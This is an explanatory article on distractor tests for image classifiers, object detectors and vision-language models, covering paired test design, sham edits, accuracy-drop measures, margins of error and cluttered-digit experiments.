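# Distractor tests of vision models: adding clutter to images and measuring the loss of recognition

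## What a distractor test is

A distractor test measures whether a computer vision model still identifies something in an image after a tester adds irrelevant material. For example, a model correctly labels a photograph of a dog as "dog". The tester then adds a birdcage beside the dog, without covering it, and runs the model on the new picture. The right answer is still "dog", so if the model now answers "bird", the addition has caused an error. The tester can count how often this happens over a few thousand photographs.

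The birdcage example comes from *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* by Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), who built a large set of such pictures called Idis. In one instruction, they asked an image-editing program to add a birdcage, a nest, a feather and a bird feeder around a dog without changing the dog.

The dog here is the target, the object or pattern that the model is meant to identify. The birdcage is a distractor, meaning anything a tester adds to the image without changing the correct answer. Clutter is a broader term for all the irrelevant visual material around the target, including what was already in the photograph. What counts as irrelevant depends on the target. *Understanding top-down attention using task-oriented ablation design* (2021) scored photographs for clutter, and objects that often appear with a class added less to the score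 for that class than objects that seldom do.

### The paired comparison

Comparing ordinary photographs is a poor way to measure the effect of clutter, because cluttered and tidy photographs also differ in other ways. In *Recognizing Objects In-the-wild* (2017), a network trained on pictures from the web correctly labelled 55.8% of a robot's cluttered views but only 23.0% of small images. If the cluttered views also show smaller objects, a comparison with tidy views will count the effect of size as an effect of clutter.

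A distractor test avoids this by pairing images. Each image has a clean version and a distracted version, with the same target and the same correct answer, and the tester compares the share of correct answers on the two versions. The difference is the drop. Bae and colleagues make many versions of each photograph, changing the number of added objects or their relation to the target while the target stays in the same place.

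Comparing a model's results with and without a distractor is valid only if nothing else changes, but adding the distractor may change the right answer. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) gave models a question about one picture together with up to five irrelevant pictures. For a question such as "Where is the wineglass?", a second picture containing a wineglass would make a second answer defensible, so they screened out pictures that could support an answer by themselves. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) required each distractor to have an obvious meaning, be factually correct and plausible, and be irrelevant to the question. A distractor could point towards a wrong answer but did not have to. They started with 800 images and kept 506 after human checks.

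The edit may also disturb the model for reasons unrelated to what it depicts. Testers can control for this with a sham edit, which changes the image in the same way but adds no meaningful distractor. Huynh and colleagues used solid black pictures of the same size as the real ones. Five real distractor pictures lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points on average, and five black ones lowered it by 3.2, so roughly a quarter of the loss came from the longer input alone. In Idis, the two versions of the dog photograph differ in size as well as in the birdcage, because the clean photographs measure 224 pixels on a side and the edited ones 1,024.

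### Three kinds of model and their correct answers

A classifier gives a whole image one label from a fixed list. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9, a set of photographs with nine labels, including dog, bird, fish and vehicle. Idis later edited the set. The classifier's answer is correct if it matches the photograph's label. If a photograph labelled "dog" also shows a birdcage, the classifier can still give only one label, and only "dog" is correct.

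An object detector finds several objects in an image and returns a box, a label and a confidence score for each, so reporting the birdcage is not a mistake. The tester wants to know whether the dog keeps its box and label after the birdcage is added. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, therefore allowed for one extra box when they compared a detector's boxes before and after pasting in an object. The tester must also choose the minimum confidence score for a detection to count. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed detections above 0.5, while Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, accepted those at 0.25 or higher.

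A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, so the correct answer depends on the question. Bae and colleagues asked "Which category best describes the main object in the image?" and gave the nine ImageNet-9 classes as options. For a photograph of a ray, the model they tested answered "Fish". After they added a tyre, it answered "Vehicle" and described the tyre as more prominent in its written reasoning. It also mistook the ray for a sea slug. The failure was partly in recognizing the ray and partly in deciding which object the question meant by "main". A different test, with a yes-or-no question about whether the image contains a fish, would have removed the second difficulty.

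### What the tester chooses

Almost anything can serve as a distractor. *Deformable Classifiers* (2017) surrounded a handwritten digit with parts of other digits, or with random fragments of digit images, none of them touching the digit in the middle. *RECAP* (2026) put an icon 40 pixels square in a corner of the picture. Other testers write the name of a wrong answer on the image (a typographic distractor) or, like Huynh and colleagues, add entire pictures. Adding a corner icon is a very different test from adding a whole photograph, so a model's drop in recognition on one is a poor predictor of its drop on the other.

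The number, size and distance of distractors are easier to vary by degrees. Idis adds one to four objects to each photograph and records the distractors' share of the combined area of target and distractors. In *Distracted Robot* (2025), a study of models that control robot arms, adding up to about five objects reduced performance, and adding more made little further difference. Rosenfeld and colleagues varied position by moving a pasted object across a photograph in ten-pixel steps, which produces about a thousand test images from a typical photograph. A distractor beside the target that does not cover it is called a flanker. In people, nearby flankers can make a target unrecognisable even though it is clear when shown alone, an effect called crowding.

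The name goes back to psychology. In the flanker task, as *A Normative Theory of Decision Making from Multiple Stimuli* (2026) describes it, people see a central arrow with other arrows on both sides and must respond only to the central one. They are slower, less accurate or both when the flankers point the other way. Bae and colleagues carry the same idea over to objects by sorting distractors according to their relation to the target:

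- An aligned distractor has an association with the target's own class, as a kennel or a dog bowl has with a dog.
- A conflicting distractor has an association with a different class. The birdcage beside the dog belongs here.
- An irrelevant distractor has neither. Idis uses umbrellas, clocks, televisions and suitcases.

Whether a distractor is aligned depends on the target, so the same birdcage is aligned when the target is a bird. None of these additions changes the right answer, but they are likely to produce different results, since an aligned distractor may even help the model answer correctly. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports a related contrast for image-text pairs, with VLMs averaging 85.2% when the two agreed and 56.7% when they conflicted. Such a gap combines the help from agreeing material with the harm from conflicting material.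 To separate them, a tester needs a third condition, either the clean image or an irrelevant distractor.

The simplest way to add a distractor is to paste it in. Rosenfeld and colleagues cut an object out of one photograph along its outline and copied it into another. This leaves every other pixel unchanged but creates an abrupt edge around the pasted object, and Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, list unnatural lighting, sizes and positions as further faults. Bae and colleagues found that crude pasting led VLMs to write in their reasoning that the photograph might be a composite. For the object photographs in Idis, they used generative editing instead, in which a program redraws the picture from a written instruction. The additions look natural, but the program may also alter or cover the target, so people had to inspect the results, and 367 of 48,600 images had to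 be remade.

Bomatter and colleagues avoided both problems by rendering whole rooms in a 3D simulator, but the resulting images were simulated. Physical staging puts real objects in front of a real camera. *iCub Detecting Gazed Objects* (2023) placed objects on a table before a humanoid robot and treated one of them, a tube of Pringles, as the distractor. The light and shadows in such images are real, but two separate shots never match as exactly as two versions of one file.

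### Corruption, occlusion, new backgrounds and adversarial patches

Several older tests also change an image and count the errors, and the best known of them add noise or blur. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 corruptions, from camera noise to fog and heavy compression, at five strengths each. Unlike a corruption, which makes the target itself harder to see and adds no new object, a distractor leaves the target clear and gives the model something else to base its answer on.

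Sun and colleagues have evidence that distractors differ from corruption in more than name. They compared ordinary VLMs with "reasoning" versions of the same models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. On the same 506 images, the reasoning versions kept an average of 1.3 points more of their clean accuracy than the ordinary ones under corruption, but 5.0 points less with distractors. If distractors were just another kind of corruption, the two results should have been similar.

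Occlusion hides part of the target. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) measures it as the fraction of the target's area that is hidden, and *Beyond the Visible* (2025) classifies occlusion below 20% as light and 40% or more as heavy. An added object can easily both distract and occlude, so careless placement will confuse the two effects. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that a pasted object disturbed the detection of other objects at 20.6% of positions, using a moderate threshold for what counts as disturbed. The figure fell to 4.5% when they discarded positions where the pasted object covered any of the others, so most but not all of the original effect was associated with overlap.

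Background replacement keeps the target and changes everything around it. Xiao and colleagues cut out the foreground of each photograph and placed it on a background from another one. For networks trained on the full ImageNet collection, accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower with backgrounds from random classes than with backgrounds from the right class. That difference reflects both the loss of a helpful background and the addition of a misleading one. A distractor test keeps the original background, as when it adds a birdcage to a photograph of a dog on a lawn.

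An adversarial patch looks most like a distractor, since it too is an extra item in the scene, but it is optimised to cause a particular error. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) adjusted the pixels of a patch p step by step to maximise the average of log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) over many images, locations and transformations. Here ŷ is the wrong label they wanted, and A is the image x with the patch pasted at location l after a rotation or rescaling t. When they put the printed patch on a table next to a banana, a classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. As a control they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster, which fooled the networks far less often. In the terms used here, the toaster picture is a conflicting distractor. It measures how much a scene can mislead a model by chance, rather than what an attacker with access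 to the model can achieve.

### Tidy training images and useful context

Models may struggle with clutter partly because of the pictures they learned from. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, observed that an image search for "dog" tends to return large dogs in the middle of the frame. They suspected that the recognition systems of the day did fairly well on such pictures but struggled with objects in the background, partly hidden or amid clutter. Their dataset averages 7.7 labelled objects per image, against 3.0 in ImageNet. Brown and colleagues suggest a second reason, which applies to classifiers. If a photograph contains several things and training counts only one label as right, the network has to learn to pick out the most salient one, and a conspicuous distractor can become the most salient.

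An object's surroundings often help identify it, and a model that ignored them would do worse on ordinary photographs. People use surroundings too, and recognise a car more easily on a road than on a lake, according to the review *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language*. Early experiments with line drawings found such an effect, but later researchers had difficulty replicating it, as Markov and Võ (2025) note in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*.

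In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) showed people and a neural network photographs of either a whole scene or a tight crop around the target. For the smallest targets, 16 to 32 pixels across, people were 4.7 times as accurate with the whole scene as with the crop, and the network was 2.5 times as accurate. For the largest targets, the factors were 1.1 and 1.05. Added material should therefore affect recognition most when the target alone gives the model little information.

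The associations a model learns between objects and their surroundings can both help and harm recognition. A birdcage in an everyday photograph is decent evidence of a bird, but the same association can mislead a model when the cage is next to a dog. Xiao and colleagues estimated in 2020 that their classifiers needed the background to get about 35% of test images right. More recent models still depend on context. Li and colleagues started with 50 yes-or-no questions about objects that suited the scenes in a set of photographs. They then kept the photographs but changed the questions to ask about objects whose presence or absence went against the scene. The accuracy scores (F1, out of 100) of four recent vision-language models fell from 96–100 to about 60. One of them, GPT-5, detected the mouse in a picture of an office but missed a large train in the same picture. The researchers had chosen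 these objects by hand; on 2,000 automatically generated questions, GPT-5 scored 78.6.

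## How the drop in accuracy is measured

A tester takes 1,000 photographs and adds one distractor to each, which gives 1,000 pairs. A model labels 900 of the clean photographs correctly and 840 of the distracted ones. Behind those two totals, 80 photographs went from right to wrong and 20 went from wrong to right. The numbers are invented, but any paired test produces a table of this kind:

| | Right with distractor | Wrong with distractor | Total |
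|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 820 | 80 | 900 |
| Wrong when clean | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

### Four measures of the loss

Testers summarise such a table in several ways:

- Drop = clean accuracy − distracted accuracy = 90.0% − 84.0% = 6.0 percentage points.
- Relative robustness = distracted accuracy / clean accuracy = 84.0 / 90.0 = 93.3%.
- Retention = pairs right both times / pairs right when clean = 820 / 900 = 91.1%.
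- Chance-corrected relative robustness = (distracted accuracy − g) / (clean accuracy − g), where g is the accuracy of pure guessing. With ten equally likely answers g is 10%, and the result is 74 / 80 = 92.5%.

Relative robustness is higher than retention here because it counts the 20 photographs that the model newly got right, while retention excludes them. The gap can be much wider. A model that lost 160 correct answers and gained 100 would have the same drop and the same relative robustness, but its retention would be 82.2%.

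Gains of this sort may be luck. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 VLMs under 19 kinds of image corruption and found that mild corruption could raise accuracy through unstable changes from wrong answers to right ones. It also compared the probabilities each model gave to the answer options before and after corruption. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the model may still choose it, and none of the four measures will change.

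Chance correction matters most when there are few options. With two options, g is 50%, and the accuracies in the example give 34 / 40 = 85.0% instead of 92.5%.

Even after correction for guessing, relative robustness can overstate how well a VLM copes with corrupted images, because VLMs answer some questions from the text alone. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) measured this in *VLM-RobustBench* by removing the images. On 532 questions from MMMU-Pro, a test of professional-level knowledge with ten options per question, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with the images and 24.4% without them, a difference of only 7.1 points. The most harmful corruption lowered its score by 7.4 points, which cancelled the entire benefit of having the images. Its relative robustness was still 76.5%, or 65.6% after correction for a guessing rate of 10%.

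Saxena and colleagues divide the drop in accuracy by the benefit of the picture, which gives 104% here. This ratio becomes erratic when the benefit is small. For the same model, it averaged −6.8% over all 133 corruption settings, which would imply that corruption helped.

Huynh and colleagues reduce the effect of guessing by asking each multiple-choice question several times, with the correct option appearing once in every position. They count the question as right only if the model answers correctly every time. With four options, random guessing scores 25% on a question asked once but only 0.4% under this rule.

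### When models change places

Suppose a second model gets 600 of the clean photographs right and 550 of the ones with distractors. Its drop is 5.0 points, which is better than the first model's 6.0, but its relative robustness is 91.7%, which is worse than the first model's 93.3%. The first model lost more correct answers, but it started with more, so it lost a smaller share of them.

This happened with two of the reasoning models that Sun and colleagues tested. Vision-R1 lost more points than R1-OneVision (11.1 against 10.7) but kept slightly more of its clean accuracy (85.6% against 85.2%). On 506 images, these differences come to about two answers, so neither ranking means much.

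The drop is more useful for estimating how many extra errors to expect, provided that clean accuracy is similar in use and in the test. Relative robustness is better for measuring how much of a model's accuracy remains. When accuracy is close to 100%, both can make a large proportional increase in errors look small. A model that falls from 99% to 97% has a drop of 2 points and a relative robustness of 98.0%, but it makes three times as many errors.

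Neither number shows which model does better on distracted images, where the first model in the example beats the second by 840 to 550. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a test of seven robot-control models under disturbances such as occlusion and delayed movement, recommends reading absolute performance and relative change together. One of its models, CogACT, completed slightly fewer tasks than another, AVA-VLA, in clean conditions (94% against 95%), but more under disturbance (58.3% against 49.7%).

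Researchers ran into the same problem when they compared older and newer classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported in 2019 that ResNet-50 made fewer errors on corrupted images than AlexNet, an earlier network. But ResNet-50 also made fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). When they measured how much errors increased from clean to corrupted images, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

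### The margin of error

Another set of 1,000 photographs would have given a somewhat different drop. To calculate the margin of error, a tester can first score each pair of images, with and without the distractor, as +1 if the distractor turned a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it did the opposite, and 0 if nothing changed. With 80 pairs scoring +1 and 20 scoring −1, the mean score is the drop, (80 − 20) / 1,000 = 0.06.

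The variance of the scores is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. Only the 100 changed pairs have a square other than zero, so the calculation is short:

- Variance = (80 + 20) / 1,000 − 0.06² = 0.0964.
- Standard error = √(0.0964 / 1,000) = 0.0098, or 0.98 points.
- 95% interval = 6.0 ± 1.96 × 0.98, or about 4.1 to 7.9 points.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this variance to compare a text model with a compressed copy of itself on the same questions. The same arithmetic applies to one model tested on two versions of the same photographs.

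Ignoring the pairing would mean treating the clean and distracted images as two unrelated samples and adding their variances: 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.2244. That gives a standard error of 1.5 points and an interval of 3.1 to 8.9. This interval is wider than the paired one because it ignores the fact that a photograph the model gets right when clean is usually one it gets right with a distractor. If the two results were unrelated, the model would get about 756 of the 1,000 photographs right both times (90% of 84%), but it actually gets 820 right both times. The difference, 0.064 as a proportion, is the covariance, and subtracting it twice from 0.2244 gives the paired variance, 0.0964.

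An unpaired test would need about 2,300 photographs in each condition to match the precision of these 1,000 pairs. In a small test, the choice between paired and unpaired testing can change the conclusion. With 200 pairs and the same proportions, the paired interval for the drop runs from 1.7 to 10.3 points, while the unpaired interval runs from −0.6 to 12.6, which includes zero.

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks only whether there is a real drop. If the distractor made no difference, the 100 changed pairs should split about evenly between losses and gains. The test statistic is (losses − gains)² / (losses + gains), here 60² / 100 = 36. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, so 36 is very strong evidence of an effect.

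The 900 unchanged pairs do not affect McNemar's statistic. Kübler and colleagues therefore suggest removing questions whose answers are unlikely to change, which saves time without weakening the test but alters the drop in accuracy. If the tester kept only the 100 changed pairs, McNemar's statistic would still be 36, but clean accuracy would be 80%, distracted accuracy 20% and the drop 60 points. The size of a drop depends partly on how many borderline images the test contains. Sui and colleagues deliberately kept 849 of 4,000 questions, favouring those whose answers changed under corruption, so the drop on their set does not estimate the drop on ordinary images.

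All of this assumes that the pairs are independent, and they often are not. The 48,600 edited images in Idis come from only 4,050 photographs, each edited in twelve ways. A dog that is hard to recognise is likely to be hard to recognise in all twelve versions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations within each group of related questions to the variance. On one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

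In an extreme version of the example, the 1,000 pairs come from 100 photographs with ten distractors each, and all ten versions of a photograph give the same result. The tester then has only 100 independent observations, so the 95% interval widens to between −0.1 and 12.1 points, and the evidence for a drop is no longer conclusive.

A model's answers can also vary when the input stays the same. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same text model twice, 1.3% of its answers changed between right and wrong, and different hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%. In the repeat run, the changes cancelled out almost exactly, so accuracy moved by only 0.02 points. Retention counts only the answers that go from right to wrong, so these changes would have lowered it to about 98.5%, based on their figures, even without a distractor. A tester who reports retention should therefore run the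 clean images twice and use the retention between those runs as the baseline.

Averaging several answers to each question also reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that, for a set of 164 programming problems, the standard error of a paired difference is about 4 points with one answer per problem and 1 to 2 points with averaging.

### Sham edits

The six points in the example are the combined effect of the distractor and of the editing that put it there. To separate them, the tester makes a third version of each photograph with a sham edit. Suppose the model's accuracy on the sham images is 88%. The drop then divides into two parts:

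(90% − 88%) + (88% − 84%) = 2 points from editing + 4 points from the distractor.

The four-point effect needs its own margin of error, calculated from a new table that pairs the sham images with the distracted ones. The subtraction also assumes that editing lowers accuracy by the same amount whether or not the picture contains a distractor.

Choosing a sham edit is harder than subtracting the drop in accuracy it causes, because the sham has to reproduce the side effects of editing without adding a distraction. If a program redraws the entire photograph to add a birdcage, a fair sham has the program redraw the photograph without adding anything. Resaving the file would alter the image too little, and the tester would blame the birdcage for damage done by the redrawing. A bright grey block in place of the birdcage may itself be distracting, and the tester would then blame the editing for the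 effect of that distraction. For a written word, the sham can be a string of meaningless letters in the same size and colour, which adds similar marks without the word's meaning. Huynh and colleagues' black pictures served much the same purpose for whole added images.

*What Generation Knows* (2026) uses a sham edit as a control and matches it to the real edit. The method compares the original and edited images pixel by pixel, selects the quarter of the changed pixels that differ most, and expands that area slightly to form a mask. It then alters the original only inside the mask, using operations that do not add, remove, move or redraw the subject. The alteration must be as strong as the real edit, measured as a root mean square over the masked pixels. Several operations produce candidates, and the one closest to the original on a standard measure of visual similarity becomes the control.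 This controls for the amount and location of change, but two changes of equal strength can still disturb a model to different degrees.

The background experiments of Xiao and colleagues show how much of a drop in accuracy can come from editing the images. One network correctly labelled 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of the images with the object cut out and placed on a different background from the same class, and 76.3% of those with a background from a random class. Accuracy fell by 19.9 points from the originals to the random-class backgrounds, but only 6.0 of those points came from changing the class of the background. The other 13.9 may not all be due to rough cutting, because the same-class images also had an unfamiliar background that might have suited the object less well.

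### Keeping the correct answer correct

If the added object is itself a possible answer, a response counted as an error may be correct. For example, if a tester pastes a cat next to a dog and the classifier outputs "cat", that label matches an object in the picture. Testers can deal with this in three ways.

Test designers can exclude objects that are on the list of labels. In Idis, Bae and colleagues added objects beside a dog that could suggest a bird, but they never added a bird. Human checkers rejected any edited image that contained an object from another class or text that revealed the class. The objects to exclude depend on the list, since an umbrella fits none of the nine classes in Idis but would be a legitimate answer for a classifier with "umbrella" among its labels. Parts of objects are harder to judge. Idis uses a bumper and a steering wheel as distractors associated with vehicles,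 and a large enough piece of a car may be hard to distinguish from a car.

The second way is to name the target in the question, which is possible with VLMs but not with ordinary classifiers. "What animal is on the lawn?" has one answer even if a birdcage is also on the lawn. The phrase "main object" in the Idis question does this only partly. Naming the target also narrows the test, because the result no longer includes failures to work out which object the question refers to.

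Finally, the tester can count an answer as correct if it names any object in the image. Suppose 30 of the 80 newly wrong answers in the example named the added object. Accepting them raises distracted accuracy from 84% to 87% and halves the drop to 3.0 points. This is fair if the task is to name something in the picture, but not if it is to identify the dog. Ordinary photographs raise the same difficulty, because many contain several objects from the label list.

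A distractor for a counting question must not be one of the things being counted, because adding a hot dog to a picture changes the answer to "How many hot dogs are there?" A distractor can also accidentally help the model find the answer. In their instructions for editing mathematical diagrams, Sun and colleagues ruled out adding any value equal to the correct answer or an intermediate result. They also ruled out covering a label needed for the solution.

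### Dose curves

Testers vary the amount of distraction and plot accuracy at each level, as in a dose–response curve, to see how the loss grows. Huynh and colleagues varied the number of irrelevant pictures. The first picture lowered average accuracy by 3.7 points, and the next four lowered it by an average of about 2.4 points each, for a total loss of 13.3 points.

The shape of the accuracy curve matters as well as the average drop. Suppose two models both have a clean accuracy of 90%. With one, two, three and four distractors, the first scores 84% every time, while the second scores 90%, 90%, 84% and 72%. Both have an average drop of 6.0 points, but the first loses accuracy as soon as one distractor is added, while the second loses none until the third and then declines further with the fourth.

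Adding distractors usually increases their total size too, so the two effects are easy to confuse. If a birdcage covers 10,000 pixels and the dog beside it covers 30,000, the birdcage makes up 25% of their combined area. Four birdcages of that size make up 57%. The tester has to shrink the four cages to 2,500 pixels each to test number alone, and enlarge a single cage in steps to test size alone. Bae and colleagues found that accuracy fell further both with larger distractors and with more of them. Each distractor they added was a different object (a nest, then a feather), so increasing the number also introduced new content.

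To measure the effect of distance, the tester moves the same distractor away from the target without changing its size. The curve of accuracy against distance should start where the two no longer overlap, so that occlusion doesn't affect the result. It makes sense to measure the gap in target widths instead of pixels, because a 50-pixel gap is larger relative to a small dog than to a large one. Moving the distractor also changes the background behind it and its distance from the edge of the frame, so the tester should average over several directions.

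Strength levels are comparable only within one type of change. Saxena and colleagues applied corruptions at low, middle and high strength, and found that the strongest reduction in brightness lowered VLMs' accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while the weakest "glass blur", which looks like a view through frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1. How severe a corruption looked to people was a poor guide to how much it harmed the models. A "small" written word and a "small" object may differ just as much in their effect.

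Averaging over types of distractor can therefore hide a serious weakness. The drop of 6.0 points in the example could be the mean of 0 for aligned distractors, 2 for irrelevant ones and 16 for conflicting ones. One of the models Saxena and colleagues tested, InternVL3.5-4B, lost an average of about 3.5 points over 133 settings on a general set of questions, but 30.5 points in the worst setting. They report the worst drop alongside a severe-failure rate, the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. This model did so in 13 of the 133 settings.

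The worst result tends to overstate the loss of accuracy, because the largest of many noisy drops is likely to be partly luck. Kübler and colleagues correct for this by simulating tests in which nothing has really changed and recording the largest apparent drop. The worst result also gets worse the more a tester searches for it. Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5% of their cut-out objects had at least one background that made a classifier answer with the background's class. Because this figure comes from a determined search, it is a poor guide to how often a random background would have the same effect.

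### Boxes before and after

Testing an object detector requires a rule for deciding when two boxes mark the same object. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels to the side, share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000 in total, so they score 0.67.

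To measure a detector's drop in accuracy, the tester compares its boxes with boxes people have drawn. A target counts as found if a box with the right label overlaps the human one by at least a set threshold, often 0.5. Each target is then either found or missed in each version of the image, so all the formulas above apply.

Rosenfeld and colleagues instead compared the detector's output after pasting in an object with its own output before. They allowed two boxes to match only if they had the same label, and chose the set of matches with the greatest total overlap, using each box at most once. The score for an image is

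S = sum of the matched overlaps / max(boxes after − 1, boxes before).

The score compares the boxes a detector draws before and after an object is pasted into the image. It is the sum of the overlaps between matching boxes, divided by the number of boxes before pasting or one less than the number after, whichever is larger. Subtracting one allows for a box around the pasted object. Suppose a detector finds a dog, a chair and a cup. After the tester pastes in a birdcage, it finds the birdcage, the dog with an overlap of 0.9 and the chair with an overlap of 0.8, but not the cup. The score is (0.9 + 0.8) / max(3 − 1, 3) = 0.57. The image counts as affected if the threshold is 0.7 but not if it is 0.5, even though the detector missed the cup.

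The threshold for matching boxes has a large effect on the result. Pasting disturbed the detector at 10.3% of positions with a threshold of 0.3, 31.3% with 0.7 and 75.6% with 0.99, where a shift of a pixel or two can be enough to count. When Rosenfeld and colleagues let boxes match regardless of label, the share at 0.5 fell from 20.6% to 15.9%, so most of the disturbances involved boxes that had moved, vanished or appeared, and not just a changed label.

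Discarding images in which the pasted object's box covered more than 20% of any original box brought the figure at 0.5 down to 6.7%.

This score measures change, so it can fall even when the detector's output improves. This happens, for example, if the detector labels a shadow as a cat in the original image and the pasted object makes that false detection disappear. The allowance of one extra box can also hide an error. If the detector misses the pasted object but draws a box somewhere else where there is no object, the false box counts as the allowed extra and does not lower the score.

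## Digits and letters among clutter, tested on networks and people

Testers can avoid the side effects of editing images by building them from scratch, placing a digit or letter on a blank background and choosing exactly what surrounds it. Some of these experiments copy older ones on human vision, so their results can also be used to compare networks with people.

### Digits among fragments

*Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) introduced the best-known set of such images, Cluttered Translated MNIST. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels on a side. Each cluttered image has one complete digit at a random position in a blank square of 60 by 60 pixels, with four 8-by-8-pixel pieces of other digits scattered over the square. The task is to identify the complete digit. A harder version has eight pieces in a square of 100 by 100 pixels.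 Because the pieces are placed at random, some can cover part of the digit, so the task mixes distraction with occlusion.

Mnih and colleagues compared ordinary networks, which process the whole image at once, with an attention-based network that processes a few small areas in turn. Each "glimpse" takes in a patch of 12 by 12 pixels at full detail and larger areas around it more coarsely. The network then calculates where to place the next glimpse. These were the error rates:

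| Network | No fragments, 60 × 60 | Four fragments, 60 × 60 | Eight fragments, 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 256 units per layer | 3.7% | 13.2% | not reported |
| Convolutional | 2.31% | 7.83% | 16.51% |
| Attention, four glimpses | 2.29% | 7.1% | 14.95% |
| Attention, eight glimpses | 1.84% | 5.23% | 10.83% |

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so it recognizes digits in varying positions better than a fully connected network does. The network with eight glimpses made 20% fewer errors than the convolutional one on images without fragments, and 33% fewer on images with four fragments. This fits the idea that a network can handle clutter by not processing it.

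Mnih and colleagues trained separate networks for each column, on images of the same kind as the test images, so the table does not show drops in the sense used so far. The 5.5 points between 2.31% and 7.83% show how much harder the cluttered task is to learn, not the effect of clutter that was absent from training. The last two columns also differ in image size as well as in the number of fragments. Eight fragments take up about 5% of the larger square, while four take up 7% of the smaller one, so the errors roughly doubled although the clutter was less dense.

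Rodríguez, Gonfaus and colleagues (2018), in *Attend and Rectify*, came closer to a real distractor test by changing the amount of clutter after training. They trained three networks on 40-by-40 images with eight fragments and tested them with between 4 and 64. One was an ordinary convolutional network, one had an extra component that learns to crop and straighten the relevant part of the image (a spatial transformer), and one had attention modules that give more weight to some parts of the image than to others. The two extended networks performed about equally well on validation images, but the one with attention modules stayed more accurate as the number of fragments changed, so accuracy at the level of clutter used in training was a poor guide to accuracy at other levels. Sixty-four fragments have 2.6 times the area of the whole image, so they must overlap one another and will often cover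 the digit. Results with that many fragments therefore measure occlusion at least as much as distraction.

In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) tested a network trained only on clean MNIST digits against 15 kinds of changes to the images, two of which lay dotted lines or zigzags over the digit. The network's accuracy was 99.22% on clean digits, 98.09% with dotted lines and 91.79% with zigzags. Zigzags lowered accuracy by 7.4 points and raised the error rate more than tenfold, from 0.78% to 8.21%.

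Further training on zigzags brought accuracy on them back to 99.05%. When Mu and Gilmer instead trained the network on 30 other kinds of change, it reached 96.13% on zigzags. On average, training on all the other changes raised accuracy on the one left out only from 90.4% to 91.7%. The gain on zigzags may have been larger because the 30 changes included plain lines and dotted lines. Training against adversarial attacks did not help with lines. One network trained that way got 98.40% of clean digits right but only 70.09% of those with zigzags.

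### Flankers around an even digit

In *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017) placed flankers beside a digit, as in experiments on human crowding, rather than using lines or random fragments, which can cover the target. They trained networks to recognise even digits, each shown alone at different positions along a horizontal line. They then tested the networks on digits with either one flanker, on the side nearer the centre or the edge of the image, or two identical flankers, one on each side.

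The flankers were odd digits from MNIST, letters in many typefaces from notMNIST, and handwritten characters from Omniglot. None of these was a possible answer, so the even digit was the only correct one.

Two flankers reduced recognition at least as much as one did, and flankers closer to the digit reduced it more. For the ordinary convolutional network, the position of the whole group in the image made little difference, as expected of a network that applies the same filters everywhere.

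The effect of similarity is less clear. Odd digits lowered accuracy slightly more than Omniglot characters, and Volokitin and colleagues concluded that flankers interfere more when they resemble the target. But the notMNIST letters, which look least like handwritten digits, lowered accuracy far more than either. Volokitin and colleagues attributed this to the letters' heavier strokes and larger number of edges. About 40% of the pixels in a notMNIST image are white, compared with about 20% in the other two collections. The amount of white therefore seems to have mattered more than resemblance, and a fair test of similarity would need flankers with equal amounts of white.

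Volokitin and colleagues attribute the effect of distance mainly to pooling, which replaces a small neighbourhood of values with the largest value in it. Pooling helps a network recognise a digit regardless of its exact position, but it also merges nearby signals, so a strong response to a flanker can displace a weaker one to the target. (Similar interference between features may partly explain why pasted objects disturb object detectors.) Removing most of the pooling did not solve the problem, since the network with the least pooling did worse than the others even on digits shown alone.

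A second type of network, modelled on the eye, provides better evidence that early merging does harm. It receives 11 square crops of the image, all centred on the same point. The smallest is 60 pixels wide, each of the others is about 1.4 times as wide as the one before, and the largest covers the whole image of 1,920 pixels. The larger crops are shrunk to 60 by 60 pixels, so the network sees fine detail at the centre and only coarse detail at the edges. Flankers did more harm when the network merged all 11 crops after its first layer than when it merged them at the end.

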